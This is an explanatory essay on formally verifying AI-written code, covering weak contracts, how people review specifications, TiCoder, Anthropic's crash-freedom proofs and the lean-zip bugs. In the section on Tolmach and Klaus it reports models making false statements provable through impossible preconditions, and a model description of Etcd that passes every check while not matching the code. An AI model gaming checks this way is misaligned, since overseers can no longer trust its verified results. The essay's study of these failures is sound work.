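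Some postconditions came with a comment explaining them in English, but even accurate comments did not improve people's judgement. When the comment left out one of the postcondition's conditions, people felt more confident, but their accuracy was 54%, compared with 63% when there was no comment. That difference was not statistically significant, though the difference from accurate comments was. This is still a reason to be cautious about having a model explain its own contract to the person who must approve it.

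In a follow-up, ten programmers thought aloud while judging five functions each. They did well when they could match the contract's clauses to the description one by one, and quickly noticed that a contract for whole numbers had no clause requiring whole numbers. In 18 of the 29 cases where they judged a postcondition wrong, they worked through an example that failed it, but usually only to confirm a suspicion. In the main experiment, people took an average of 97 seconds to wrongly accept a postcondition and 123 seconds to rightly reject one.

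### What experts miss and what they catch

Comparable experiments on Dafny, Verus or Lean contracts seem to be lacking. But automatic tests have exposed mistakes in experts' judgements of Dafny contracts. One was GPT-4's contract for the shared elements of two arrays, which the researchers who compiled the dataset had reviewed by hand and labelled strong. With a and b for the arrays and r for the result, its first clause amounts to this:

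```
ensures forall x :: x in r ==> x in a && x in b
```

The second clause forbids repeats. The empty list satisfies both clauses, just as it satisfies contract W. Changing `==>` to `<==>` repairs the contract by also requiring every shared element to be in the result. The second clause is still needed to prevent repeats.

Lahiri found this error by testing the contract for the largest difference between two elements on altered outputs. The same tests revealed a second contract that the researchers had mislabelled as strong, for removing the elements of one array from another. It required every element of the result to be in the first array and not in the second, but did not require the result to include all such elements. The tool could test fewer than half of the dataset's specifications, so the rest may contain more such errors.

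Lahiri's 2026 article also reports that the tests found two inconsistent specifications, but the 2024 paper lists three such tasks. In all three, the researchers had miscopied a value from the original tests, such as 31 instead of 32, so the specifications may have been fine.

Mistakes like these also matter for research, because researchers use human labels to evaluate automatic checks. Misu and colleagues compared their scores with the verdicts of two experienced Java programmers, who did not know which model had written a specification or what score it had received. Hiding this information prevents one kind of bias, but either the score or the verdict could have been wrong for the 33 specifications on which they disagreed.

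Expert review also catches errors that automatic checks miss. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had AI models write Lean specifications and code for programming problems. Each postcondition came with a second version that a computer could run, and a proof that the two versions agreed. The researchers then reviewed by hand 300 problems that had already passed test cases and review by AI judges, and found errors in 21. In nine cases both versions contained the same misunderstanding, so the proof that they agreed could not reveal it.

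After the reviewers had caught 21 errors, an attempt to prove the code correct exposed one more. A proof attempt would not normally expose a weak postcondition, so other errors may remain, and the share that the reviewers caught is unknown.

### A published postcondition, line by line

Specialists can also overlook gaps in contracts they write themselves. An example is the two-line Python postcondition for reading B of "remove duplicates" in Lahiri's 2026 article. With s for the input and r for the result, it reads:

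```
assert all(s.count(x) == 1 for x in r)
assert all(x in r for x in s if s.count(x) == 1)
```

For the input [1,2,3,2,4], the result [1,1,3,4] has an extra 1. The first line counts how often each element of the result occurs in the input. The elements 1, 1, 3 and 4 each have a count of one, so the line is true. The extra 1 doesn't change this, because the line counts occurrences only in `s`, never in `r`.

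The second line checks that every element that occurs once in the input, here 1, 3 and 4, is in the result. All three are, and in Python `x in r` is true however many times x appears in `r`. So the second line is also true, and the postcondition accepts [1,1,3,4].

Other results for the same input come out as follows:

| Result | First line | Second line | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1,3,4] | true | true | accepted |
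| [] | true, since there is nothing to check | false, since 1 is missing | rejected |
| [1,2,3,4] | false, since 2 occurs twice in the input | true | rejected |
| [1,1,3,4] | true | true | accepted |
| [4,3,1] | true | true | accepted |

The postcondition distinguishes reading B from reading A, which is its purpose in the article. It also rejects the empty list, the usual test for a weak contract. A reader who tried only those two outputs would probably approve it. But for this input it accepts infinitely many outputs, because any list made up of 1s, 3s and 4s passes if each number appears at least once. There are six such lists of length three, 36 of length four and 150 of length five.

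A third line, `assert len(r) == len(set(r))`, forbids repeats and leaves only the six lists of length three, the same ones that contract B accepts. An owner who wants the original order could replace all three lines with one:

```
assert r == [x for x in s if s.count(x) == 1]
```

This accepts only [1,3,4]. It would be too strong for an owner who doesn't care about order.

### Judging examples

A reviewer needs no knowledge of logic to see that [1,1,3,4] is the wrong answer, but thinking of that example is harder. Siu and colleagues therefore propose showing reviewers example behaviours alongside a specification, though they did not test this. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that generates such examples from a formula. The researchers used it to revise their own draft formulas for dangerous traffic situations and found it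 useful, even though they had backgrounds in logic. Their evidence is their own experience, with no comparison group.

TiCoder, the system that asks users about tests, has undergone a controlled study. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, explain how it chooses its questions. The language model that writes the candidate programs also writes a set of tests, each consisting of an input and a proposed output. TiCoder runs every program on every test and scores the test by how evenly it divides the programs:

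```
score = smaller group / larger group
        (the groups are the programs that pass and the programs that fail)
```

A score of 1 means the programs split evenly, so either answer from the user eliminates half of them. A score of 0 means the programs all pass or all fail.

Suppose there are ten candidates for "remove duplicates". Five keep the first copy of each element in the original order, two keep one copy of each and sort the result, and three follow reading B.

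| Test | Pass | Fail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2,1,2] gives [2,1] | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| [1,2,3,2,4] gives [1,2,3,4] | 7 | 3 | 0.43 |
| [1,2,3] gives [1,2,3] | 10 | 0 | 0 |

TiCoder presents the test on [2,1,2] first. An owner who wants reading B rejects it, which eliminates the five programs that pass. The test on [1,2,3,2,4] now divides the remaining five into two and three, so TiCoder presents that next. The owner rejects it too, leaving only the three programs for reading B.

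The user can also answer that the result is undefined. In one of the paper's examples, the highest-scoring test used an empty list, on which 61 of 80 candidates crashed. The function had no defined result for an empty list, so the user's answer eliminated no candidates.

This method depends on the candidate programs producing different outputs. Suppose the owner wants to clean up sensor readings by removing only consecutive repeats, so that [1,1,2,1] becomes [1,2,1]. None of the ten programs does this. The owner answers no to both questions, since [2,1,2] and [1,2,3,2,4] should stay as they are, and TiCoder is left with the three programs for reading B. These all produce the same outputs, so every further test scores 0 and the ranking can't favor one that would reveal the problem. The owner could answer every question correctly and still receive a program for reading B.

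In another version of TiCoder, a user who rejects a test also supplies the right output. The owner would then answer the first question with [2,1,2], which would eliminate all ten programs and show that none was suitable. This works only if TiCoder happens to ask about an input for which the owner wants a different output from the ones the candidates produce. When six models all wrote programs that copied a file in the wrong direction, TiCoder would have found no disagreement about the direction on which to base a question.

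### The TiCoder study

Fakhoury and colleagues tested both versions with 15 people. The study's table lists six from industry and nine from academia, though Lahiri calls them professional developers in a 2026 article. Each person did three tasks, each with a different assistant, and had to decide which of several AI-written programs was correct, if any. The ordinary assistant showed five programs, only one of them correct. The other two began with questions about two tests and removed the programs that conflicted with the answers.

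| Assistant | Correct evaluations |
|---|---|
| Five programs, no questions | 40% |
| User says whether each test should pass | 84% |
| User supplies the output for each test | 64% |

Only the rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant. Participants also reported less mental effort with both versions of TiCoder and spent no more time on the task.

The study compared reading code with reading code after answering questions about examples. No participant read a formal contract, so the study doesn't show that examples are easier to judge than formulas, though the other experiments make that plausible. Part of the gain may also have come from choosing among fewer programs, since correct answers reduced the five programs to three or four. The study had only 15 participants and three small tasks, so the exact percentages could easily change in a larger one.

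One task suggests why people found it easier to recognize an answer than to supply one. The function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone agreed when TiCoder proposed 0 for the list [1,2,4,6], but half of the people who had to supply the output themselves wrote 3. Perhaps some of those who agreed with 0 would also have agreed with 3 if TiCoder had proposed it. In another task, however, the proposed outputs were wrong and everyone who saw them rejected them.

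A wrong answer eliminates every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential that users can skip a question. They also ran TiCoder with a simulated user who always answered correctly. On one set of Python problems, GPT-4's top-ranked program was correct 67% of the time before any questions, 82% after one question, and 84% after five. Real users make mistakes, so these figures are upper limits.

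### What automatic checks do for a reviewer

A reviewer who reads a contract has to search the outputs it accepts for a bad one, and people tend to stop early. A machine can do the search and show the reviewer what it finds. In the benchmarks VeriContest and CLEVER, people overlooked errors while reading but could recognize them once somebody pointed to a specific case.

This also exposes misreadings, even ones the tool has also made. If a tool has adopted reading A and shows the owner that contract A requires a 2 in the result for [1,2,3,2,4], an owner who wants reading B can see the mistake at once. The tool only needs to choose an input with a repeat and display what the contract accepts.

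For the published postcondition, such a tool might display both [1,1,3,4] and [4,3,1]. Anyone who wants reading B would presumably call the extra 1 an error. Whether [4,3,1] is also an error depends on whether the owner cares about order, which only the owner can decide.

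## Whether weak specifications undercut verification of AI-written code

AI models write many weak contracts, and people approve many of the faulty contracts they read. A sceptic can combine these findings with the limit on automatic checks and argue as follows:

1. Models will write most specifications.
2. Many of those specifications will be weak.
3. No automatic check can certify that a specification is adequate.
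4. People will not review specifications well.
5. So the word "verified" will be no reason to trust AI-written code.

It is true that no automatic check can certify that a formal specification captures intent. Whether many specifications will be weak depends largely on how developers prompt and train the models. The remaining premises are predictions about who will write and review specifications, and developers can influence who does each.

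### Choosing what to prove

Models will probably write most specifications, if each contract is counted equally. But people need to take responsibility for only the outermost statements and the rest of the trusted base. AlphaProof Code and PDD Kit both divide the work roughly this way.

Owners can reduce the work further by choosing a property that suits many programs. For example, almost nobody wants a program to crash when it reads a damaged file, so a person can approve a requirement against such crashes once, and a machine can then apply it to any number of programs.

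Crash-freedom is a weak specification for nearly every owner, because a program can return a wrong answer without crashing. But it is rarely too strong, since few owners would accept a crash, though some programs do stop on purpose, for example when they run out of memory. Owners who want reading A or reading B of "remove duplicates" disagree about the result for [1,2,3,2,4], but neither wants a crash, so the ambiguity doesn't matter for this property.

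### Crash-freedom for 123 libraries

The largest project of this kind is a collaboration between Anthropic and Theorem, a startup that sells verification tools. Jason Gross, a Theorem founder, told VentureBeat that the tools suit engineering teams who need correctness guarantees before merging changes (*Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship*). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced the results on 22 October.

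The project began with existing fuzz tests. Fuzzing means running a program on a great many automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Google runs a service called OSS-Fuzz that does this continuously for open-source libraries. Each library has one or more entry points, which are small programs that take a block of bytes and pass it to the library's functions. Anthropic and Theorem turned each test into a theorem:

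```
fuzz test:  run the program on many inputs b and watch for a crash
theorem:    for every input b under 64 MB, the program exits normally
```

A normal exit here means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion. An assertion is a condition the program checks as it runs, stopping if the condition is false. A byte has 256 possible values, so the number of inputs the theorem covers has more than 150 million digits. Fuzzing could test only a negligible fraction of these inputs.

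According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved such theorems for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. Anthropic said the work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the total length of the proofs as about 180 million lines. The proof for a program with 18,000 machine instructions took around 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction.

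These theorems are about compiled programs, not source code, so a compiler bug can't invalidate them, and one model of the processor works for libraries in any programming language. The model covers RISC-V, an open processor design, and how Linux treats a single-threaded program that has a fixed amount of memory and contains all its library code in one file.

While attempting the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had not exposed. OpenNET's examples include a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for some data, and attackers can sometimes use this to take control. When Claude had to change a library to prove the theorem, the guarantee covers only the repaired version, not the copies people already use.

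In a comparison with seven planted bugs, random tests reportedly missed five and proof missed none. Proof's perfect score is not very surprising, because a bug that can cause a crash on an allowed input makes the theorem false, and a sound checker accepts no proof of a false statement. The five misses are more informative, because they suggest that many such bugs appear only on rare inputs. But seven is a small sample, and the comparison provides no evidence about bugs that leave the theorem true.

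Anthropic and Theorem benefit commercially from good results. That could affect which results they publicize, but not whether Rocq accepts a proof. Their release includes specifications for the entry points that Claude failed to prove, as well as proofs for those that needed no changes to the code and some of the trusted components. Anthropic has invited others to check the work.

The project is a good counterexample to the premise that models will write the specifications that matter. The fuzz tests existed before anyone planned a proof, so nobody wrote them to make proving easy. The entry points also share one definition of a normal exit, which spreads the work of review across them. If specialists spent 100 hours (an invented figure) checking the definition and the processor model, that would come to 25 minutes for each entry point. Somebody would still have to look at what each entry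 point calls.

### What a program can do without crashing

An XML reader that rejects every file as invalid never crashes, and neither does a deduplication program that always returns an empty list. The theorems therefore don't establish that the 123 libraries do what people use them for.

What a theorem rules out depends on the assertions in the fuzz test. An entry point for a compression library might compress the input, decompress it, and assert that the result equals the original. Since a failed assertion counts as a crash, the theorem would include a substantial correctness claim. An entry point that only opens and closes a file would yield a much weaker theorem, though each would count as one of the 239.

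Logic bugs, which Anthropic studied separately, mostly fall outside crash-freedom. A database that returns the wrong rows exits normally.

The theorems also don't cover inputs of 64 MB or more, functions that no entry point reaches, multithreaded programs, libraries loaded while a program runs, or faults in real hardware. Most desktop computers and servers have x86 processors, for which a compiler produces different machine code from the same source. The proof about the RISC-V version is good evidence about the x86 version but doesn't cover it. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes an effort to close this gap with a proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux. Leip notes that x86 is harder to model than RISC-V.

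In one of the two stronger results from Anthropic's project, Claude proved that code in the Linux kernel for the compression format zlib follows the format's published standard. Here the standard defines the intended behavior, and developers have already agreed to follow it.

For the other result, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the usual Python interpreter, behaves. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters, and the results matched 99.95% of the time. This comparison also tests the description, because if the new interpreter provably follows it, a difference from CPython suggests that the description is wrong about CPython. The results differed for roughly 850 programs, and OpenNET reports that the differences were known edge cases.

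### A verified compression library with two bugs

Another zlib project illustrates how a program can have valid proofs and still fail. Ten AI agents, working without supervision, wrote a library called lean-zip in Lean and proved theorems about it. The post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* gives one of the main theorems, which in simplified notation is:

```
for every block of data smaller than 1 GB, and every compression level:
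    decompress(compress(data, level)) = data
```

The theorem rules out any loss of data between compressing and decompressing, which is what most users care about. By itself, though, it is weak, because it would also be true if both functions returned their input unchanged. The files would then be no smaller, and other software couldn't read them as zlib. The theorem also doesn't specify what decompress does with a file that compress didn't produce, such as one from an attacker. The agents' other proofs, about the compression method and its checksums, cover some of what this theorem omits.

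The post's author removed the theorems and documentation from the code so that an AI model looking for bugs would not give up after learning that the code was verified. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 files by hand to imitate known attacks on zlib software. After 105,823,818 runs, it had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but two bugs in nearby code.

One bug was in lean-zip's ZIP archive reader, about which the agents had proved nothing. An archive lists the compressed size of each file, and the code used this number without comparing it with the size of the archive. A 156-byte archive could therefore list a file of several exabytes, and lean-zip would crash trying to reserve that much memory. The standard unzip program checks the number and continues.

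The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, because it needs 24 bytes for its own records. A 64-bit processor keeps only the remainder after dividing by 2⁶⁴, so a large enough n makes the sum wrap round:

```
n       =  2⁶⁴ − 1
n + 24  =  2⁶⁴ + 23,  which the processor stores as 23
```

The runtime then reserves 23 bytes, and the program tries to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them. A ZIP file that specifies this size can trigger the overflow. The bug had been in every version of Lean 4.

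The crash came from code with no specification, and the overflow came from the trusted base, since proofs about a Lean program assume that the runtime executes the program correctly. Neither bug reveals an invalid proof or violates the theorem about compressing and decompressing. If someone had specified and proved that the archive reader rejects impossible sizes, it would have rejected both files, but other programs could still have triggered the runtime fault.

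The experiment supports the author's favourable conclusion about verification. Zlib software written in C has had similar bugs for decades. In a 2011 study that the author also cites, random testing of CompCert, a verified C compiler, found bugs only in its unverified parts. But the post describes the claim for lean-zip as a guarantee that the whole implementation has no bugs. Someone who chose lean-zip for that reason to open archives from strangers would have been exposed to both problems.

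### How long a specification is

One reply to the premise about poor reviewing is that specifications are often much shorter than the code. A contract for sorting integers takes two lines whether the program takes ten or a thousand, and the lean-zip theorem fits in four. In an hour, a reviewer can examine a few lines far more carefully than a few thousand.

This helps, but even short specifications can be hard to judge. The Python programmers approved half of the incorrect postconditions, although each was only a line or two long.

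Some specifications are also no shorter than the program. For reading B with the original order preserved, the natural Python program is:

```
return [x for x in s if s.count(x) == 1]
```

The shortest exact postcondition requires the result to equal that same expression. Anyone who can judge the postcondition can judge the program, so proving that they match adds nothing. Proof becomes useful for this task when a faster program replaces the simple one, because the simple one can then serve as the specification. For a list of 10,000 elements, the simple version makes 10,000 passes, while a program that keeps a running tally needs only two.

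At the other extreme, some systems have no specification except their own code. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, point out that Python has a reference manual but no precise definition, so in practice the language is whatever CPython does. They had Claude Opus 5.5 translate CPython functions into Lean line by line, test each translation against the original on tens of thousands of inputs, and prove theorems about it. A second agent reviewed each function. The resulting 613,318 lines of Lean, including proofs, cover 16% of CPython.

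One of the functions calculates how many numbers are in a range. For numbers from lo up to but not including hi, in steps of a positive size, both the C code and the Lean copy use this formula, with the division rounded down:

```
1 + (hi − 1 − lo) / step
```

For a range from 0 up to 10 in steps of 3, the formula gives 1 + 9/3 = 4, counting 0, 3, 6 and 9. A person who reads the Lean copy must work out why the formula is right, as they would with the C code. It would be easier to review the statement "the result is the number of values lo, lo + step, lo + 2 × step and so on that are below hi", and a machine could then prove that the formula agrees with it.

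A copy can reproduce the original's mistakes, but making it was still worthwhile. To prove anything about a function, the agents had to work out what it did in unusual cases, such as when an object changes a dictionary while the dictionary is being searched. This led to 418 bug reports. Andrews and Zhang say that most of the bugs are small, but that about 55 let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

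Reviewers face obstacles besides length. In *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language*, Hansen (2026) rejects the hope that models will let people produce verified code without understanding its fundamentals. Hansen also thinks existing tools are too hard to use and understand, and wants a verifiable language that ordinary engineers will adopt. Adopting one would improve reviewing if engineers learned to read contracts well, but skill in Python did not help the people who judged Python postconditions.

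### Where the work has moved

Even strong supporters of verification accept that specifications are now the difficult part. Kleppmann predicted in *Prediction* (2025) that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering, mainly by lowering its cost. The proof for seL4, an operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of C, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. For most software, the bugs would cost less than such a proof. If models write the proofs, verification could become worth its cost for more software. Mistakes in the models' proofs don't matter, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again.

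Kleppmann says the challenge will move to defining the specification, and asks how people will know that the proved properties are the ones they cared about. Part of the answer is that writing a specification is far easier than writing a proof by hand. Kleppmann also expects models to translate between formal and natural language, and considers the risk of losing meaning in translation manageable. The experiments with reviewers make that assessment look optimistic.

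Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, says in an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that although Lean is a large program, users need to trust only its kernel to believe a result proved in it. They can also export a proof and check it again with other checkers, two of which are themselves verified. This is a strong reply to the worry that a model might get Lean to accept a false proof, but it doesn't address weak specifications.

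Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say that as proofs get cheaper, the bottleneck moves to specification, modelling, and the choice of assumptions. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of expertise, so it suits them to say so, but they give concrete evidence. One of their examples comes from a benchmark called FaithformBench, which gave models false steps of reasoning to translate into Lean. One step was:

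```
3^x = 5,  so  3^(x+2) = 51
```

If 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) is 45, because it is 9 times 3^x. A model translated a step that gave a different answer into Lean, but it declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the theorem is true only because its precondition is impossible. This made the false step provable, even though the translation kept every symbol in the original. The models that were best at translating correct statements did this most often.

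Tolmach and Klaus also warn that a model's formal description of a program may not match the program. SysMoBench, another benchmark, had Claude describe how the database Etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping several computers in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the description from the original Raft paper. The result passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Leading models' descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for matching the real code. Proofs about compiled programs, like Anthropic's, avoid this problem because they start from the machine code.

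Formalization can still help find bugs even when the specification is weak. Tolmach and Klaus begin with a report from Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, that Claude formalized one of Anthropic's own software packages and proposed 16 sets of fixes after a couple of short prompts. Each fix can be judged by itself, so its value doesn't depend on whether anyone reviewed the specification, but a claim that the package has no bugs left would depend entirely on that review.

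### The word "verified"

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) proposes that people stop saying "formally verified software" and say instead that someone has verified certain properties of a certain system. He is sceptical of the term but optimistic about the technique, and he makes the proposal because AI has been successful with it.

Keles says that when people heard CompCert or seL4 was formally verified, they assumed the proved properties were worthwhile. Proofs took years, researchers staked their reputations on them, and other experts reviewed and built on the results. All this was indirect evidence that the specification was worthwhile. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, and a model can now prove a trivial property in an afternoon, so the existence of a proof no longer provides that evidence.

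He also contrasts a proof with a bug report, which needs only one failing input that anyone can try. A proof has to cover every input, so a mistake in a definition or in the model of the machine can undermine the whole proof. He considers the trusted base huge even for proofs about compiled programs, because it includes models of the processor and Linux.

A commercial dispute shows what can happen when people take "verified" as a general promise. *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (Symbolic Software, February 2026) described five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company known for verified code. Symbolic Software says Cryspen closed its proposed fixes and accused it of acting in bad faith, then published a response about the strengths and limits of formal verification. This is one side's account, and Symbolic Software also writes cryptographic code.

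One of the faults was a missing check for a zero result in a key exchange. Two computers can agree on a secret key by combining private numbers with values they send each other, but certain malformed values make the result zero whatever the private numbers are. The published standard requires a program to stop if this happens, but one of the libraries didn't check for it, as Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) explains. A proof can catch such an omission only if it covers that code and its specification includes the check. A customer who knows only that a library is "verified" can't tell whether either is true.

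Under Keles's proposal, Anthropic's result would read "239 entry points exit normally on inputs under 64 MB, on a model of RISC-V and Linux". That wording is much less likely to mislead, and he credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with stating such limits. The improvement may be smaller for ordinary software. A label for contract W would read "every element of the result is in the input, and none repeats", and a hurried owner could mistake that for a full description of removing duplicates.

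### Guarantees about the physical world

A related dispute concerns the much larger claims in "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024), where David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose building AI systems with a quantitative guarantee of safety. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

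The structure resembles Jackson's entailment, with the world model supplying the facts about the environment. For an AI system that designs medicines, those facts would include a lot of human biology.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects to this step. He argues that formal verification derives guarantees from complete sets of symbolic rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to that. Even if they did, it would be hard for software to collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive a strong guarantee. He says engineers have understood these limits for decades.

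Supporters can answer that a world model doesn't have to be complete if it is cautious. The specification for the drone near a no-fly zone allowed 20 metres for stopping and 5 for measurement error. If a strong tailwind could increase the stopping distance to 60 metres, the specification could require braking 65 metres from the zone. The guarantee would then hold in worse weather, even though nobody had modelled the wind exactly.

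But caution also limits what a system can do. A drone that must brake 65 metres away can't deliver to a house 40 metres from the zone, and with enough caution it never takes off. So the disagreement is about whether, for a given task, a world model can be cautious enough to be true and still let the system do its job. That seems achievable for a lift or a drone with a simple boundary. Nobody has shown it for a system that gives medical advice or negotiates with people, and Dickson's objection is strongest for those systems.

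Even with a perfect world model, the safety specification would still need checking. A system that defrauded people could satisfy a specification that prohibited physical injury but not fraud. Progress in biology or physics wouldn't close this gap, because it concerns what people want rather than the knowledge of the world that Dickson's objection is about.

### Whether a weak proof is worse than no proof

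A proof against a weak specification can't harm the program. At worst it establishes nothing, as with `ensures true`, and otherwise it rules out some faults. Some critics say such a proof is still worse than no proof because it misleads people, but any harm would have to come from what people do differently because of it, such as skipping tests.

As an invented example, suppose 100 out of 1,000 AI-written programs are faulty. Tests and ordinary code review catch 60% of the faulty programs. Attempting a proof against a weak contract exposes 30% of the faulty programs, independently of which ones the tests catch.

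```
tests and review only:               100 × 0.4        =  40 faulty programs released
tests and review, plus the proof:    100 × 0.7 × 0.4  =  28
the proof alone:                     100 × 0.7        =  70
```

Adding the proof to the other checks reduces the number of faulty programs from 40 to 28, but relying on the proof alone raises it to 70. If t is the share that tests and review catch, the number stays at 40 when 70 × (1 − t) = 40, which gives t ≈ 0.43. The owner is therefore worse off only if having the proof reduces testing so much that this share falls from 60% to below 43%.

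A proof against an empty contract exposes no wrong answers, so any reduction in testing lets more faults through. The harm from a weak proof therefore depends on how weak the contract is and how much people cut back on testing.

No experiment seems to have measured how much people relax their scrutiny of a program when they hear it is verified, but there are reasons to think they would. Kleppmann looks forward to not looking at AI-generated code at all, much as programmers today don't look at the machine code a compiler produces. That would be reasonable with an adequate specification but a mistake with contract W, and the owner might not know which kind of specification they had.

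So a weak specification is worse than none for some owners, but not as a general rule. Crash freedom is a weak specification that is clearly better than none. The crash-freedom proofs exposed hundreds of bugs, and they give a library's maintainers no reason to stop testing whether the library gives the right answers.

### Whether a weak proof is always better than tests

A proof against a weak specification can miss an error that a single test catches. The program that always returns the empty list provably satisfies contract W, but it fails a test on [1,2,3,2,4], whichever reading the test follows. It is a counterexample to the claim, sometimes made by enthusiasts, that a proof is never worse than tests written by a model because a proof covers every input and tests cover only a few.

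A set of tests is a specification that fixes the exact output for the tested inputs and accepts any output for all others. Contract W accepts many outputs for every input but never accepts a repeat. Neither specification is stronger than the other, so each catches faults that the other misses.

| Fault in the program | Proof against contract W | A few tests with expected outputs |
|---|---|---|
| It always returns the empty list | accepts the program | catch the fault |
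| It leaves repeats in lists longer than 1,000 elements | exposes the fault | miss it unless one of the inputs is that long |
| It follows reading A when the owner wants B | accepts the program | miss it if the model that wrote them assumed A |
| The runtime reserves too little memory | accepts the program | can catch it, because they run the real program |

Tests are also easier for an owner to review, since they contain no formal notation.

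Developers can get most of both benefits by adding the expected outputs to the contract. For reading B, the extra clause would be:

```
ensures s == [1,2,3,2,4] ==> multiset(r) == multiset([1,3,4])
```

A proof against W with this clause rules out everything the corresponding test would, and also rules out repeats for every input. The contract is still weak, because it accepts a program that returns the empty list for every list except the tested one.

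Even then, the test is still worth running, because it runs the program itself on a real processor and runtime, whereas the proof concerns a model of how the program runs. The overflow in Lean's runtime was found because somebody ran lean-zip 105 million times after the proofs were finished.
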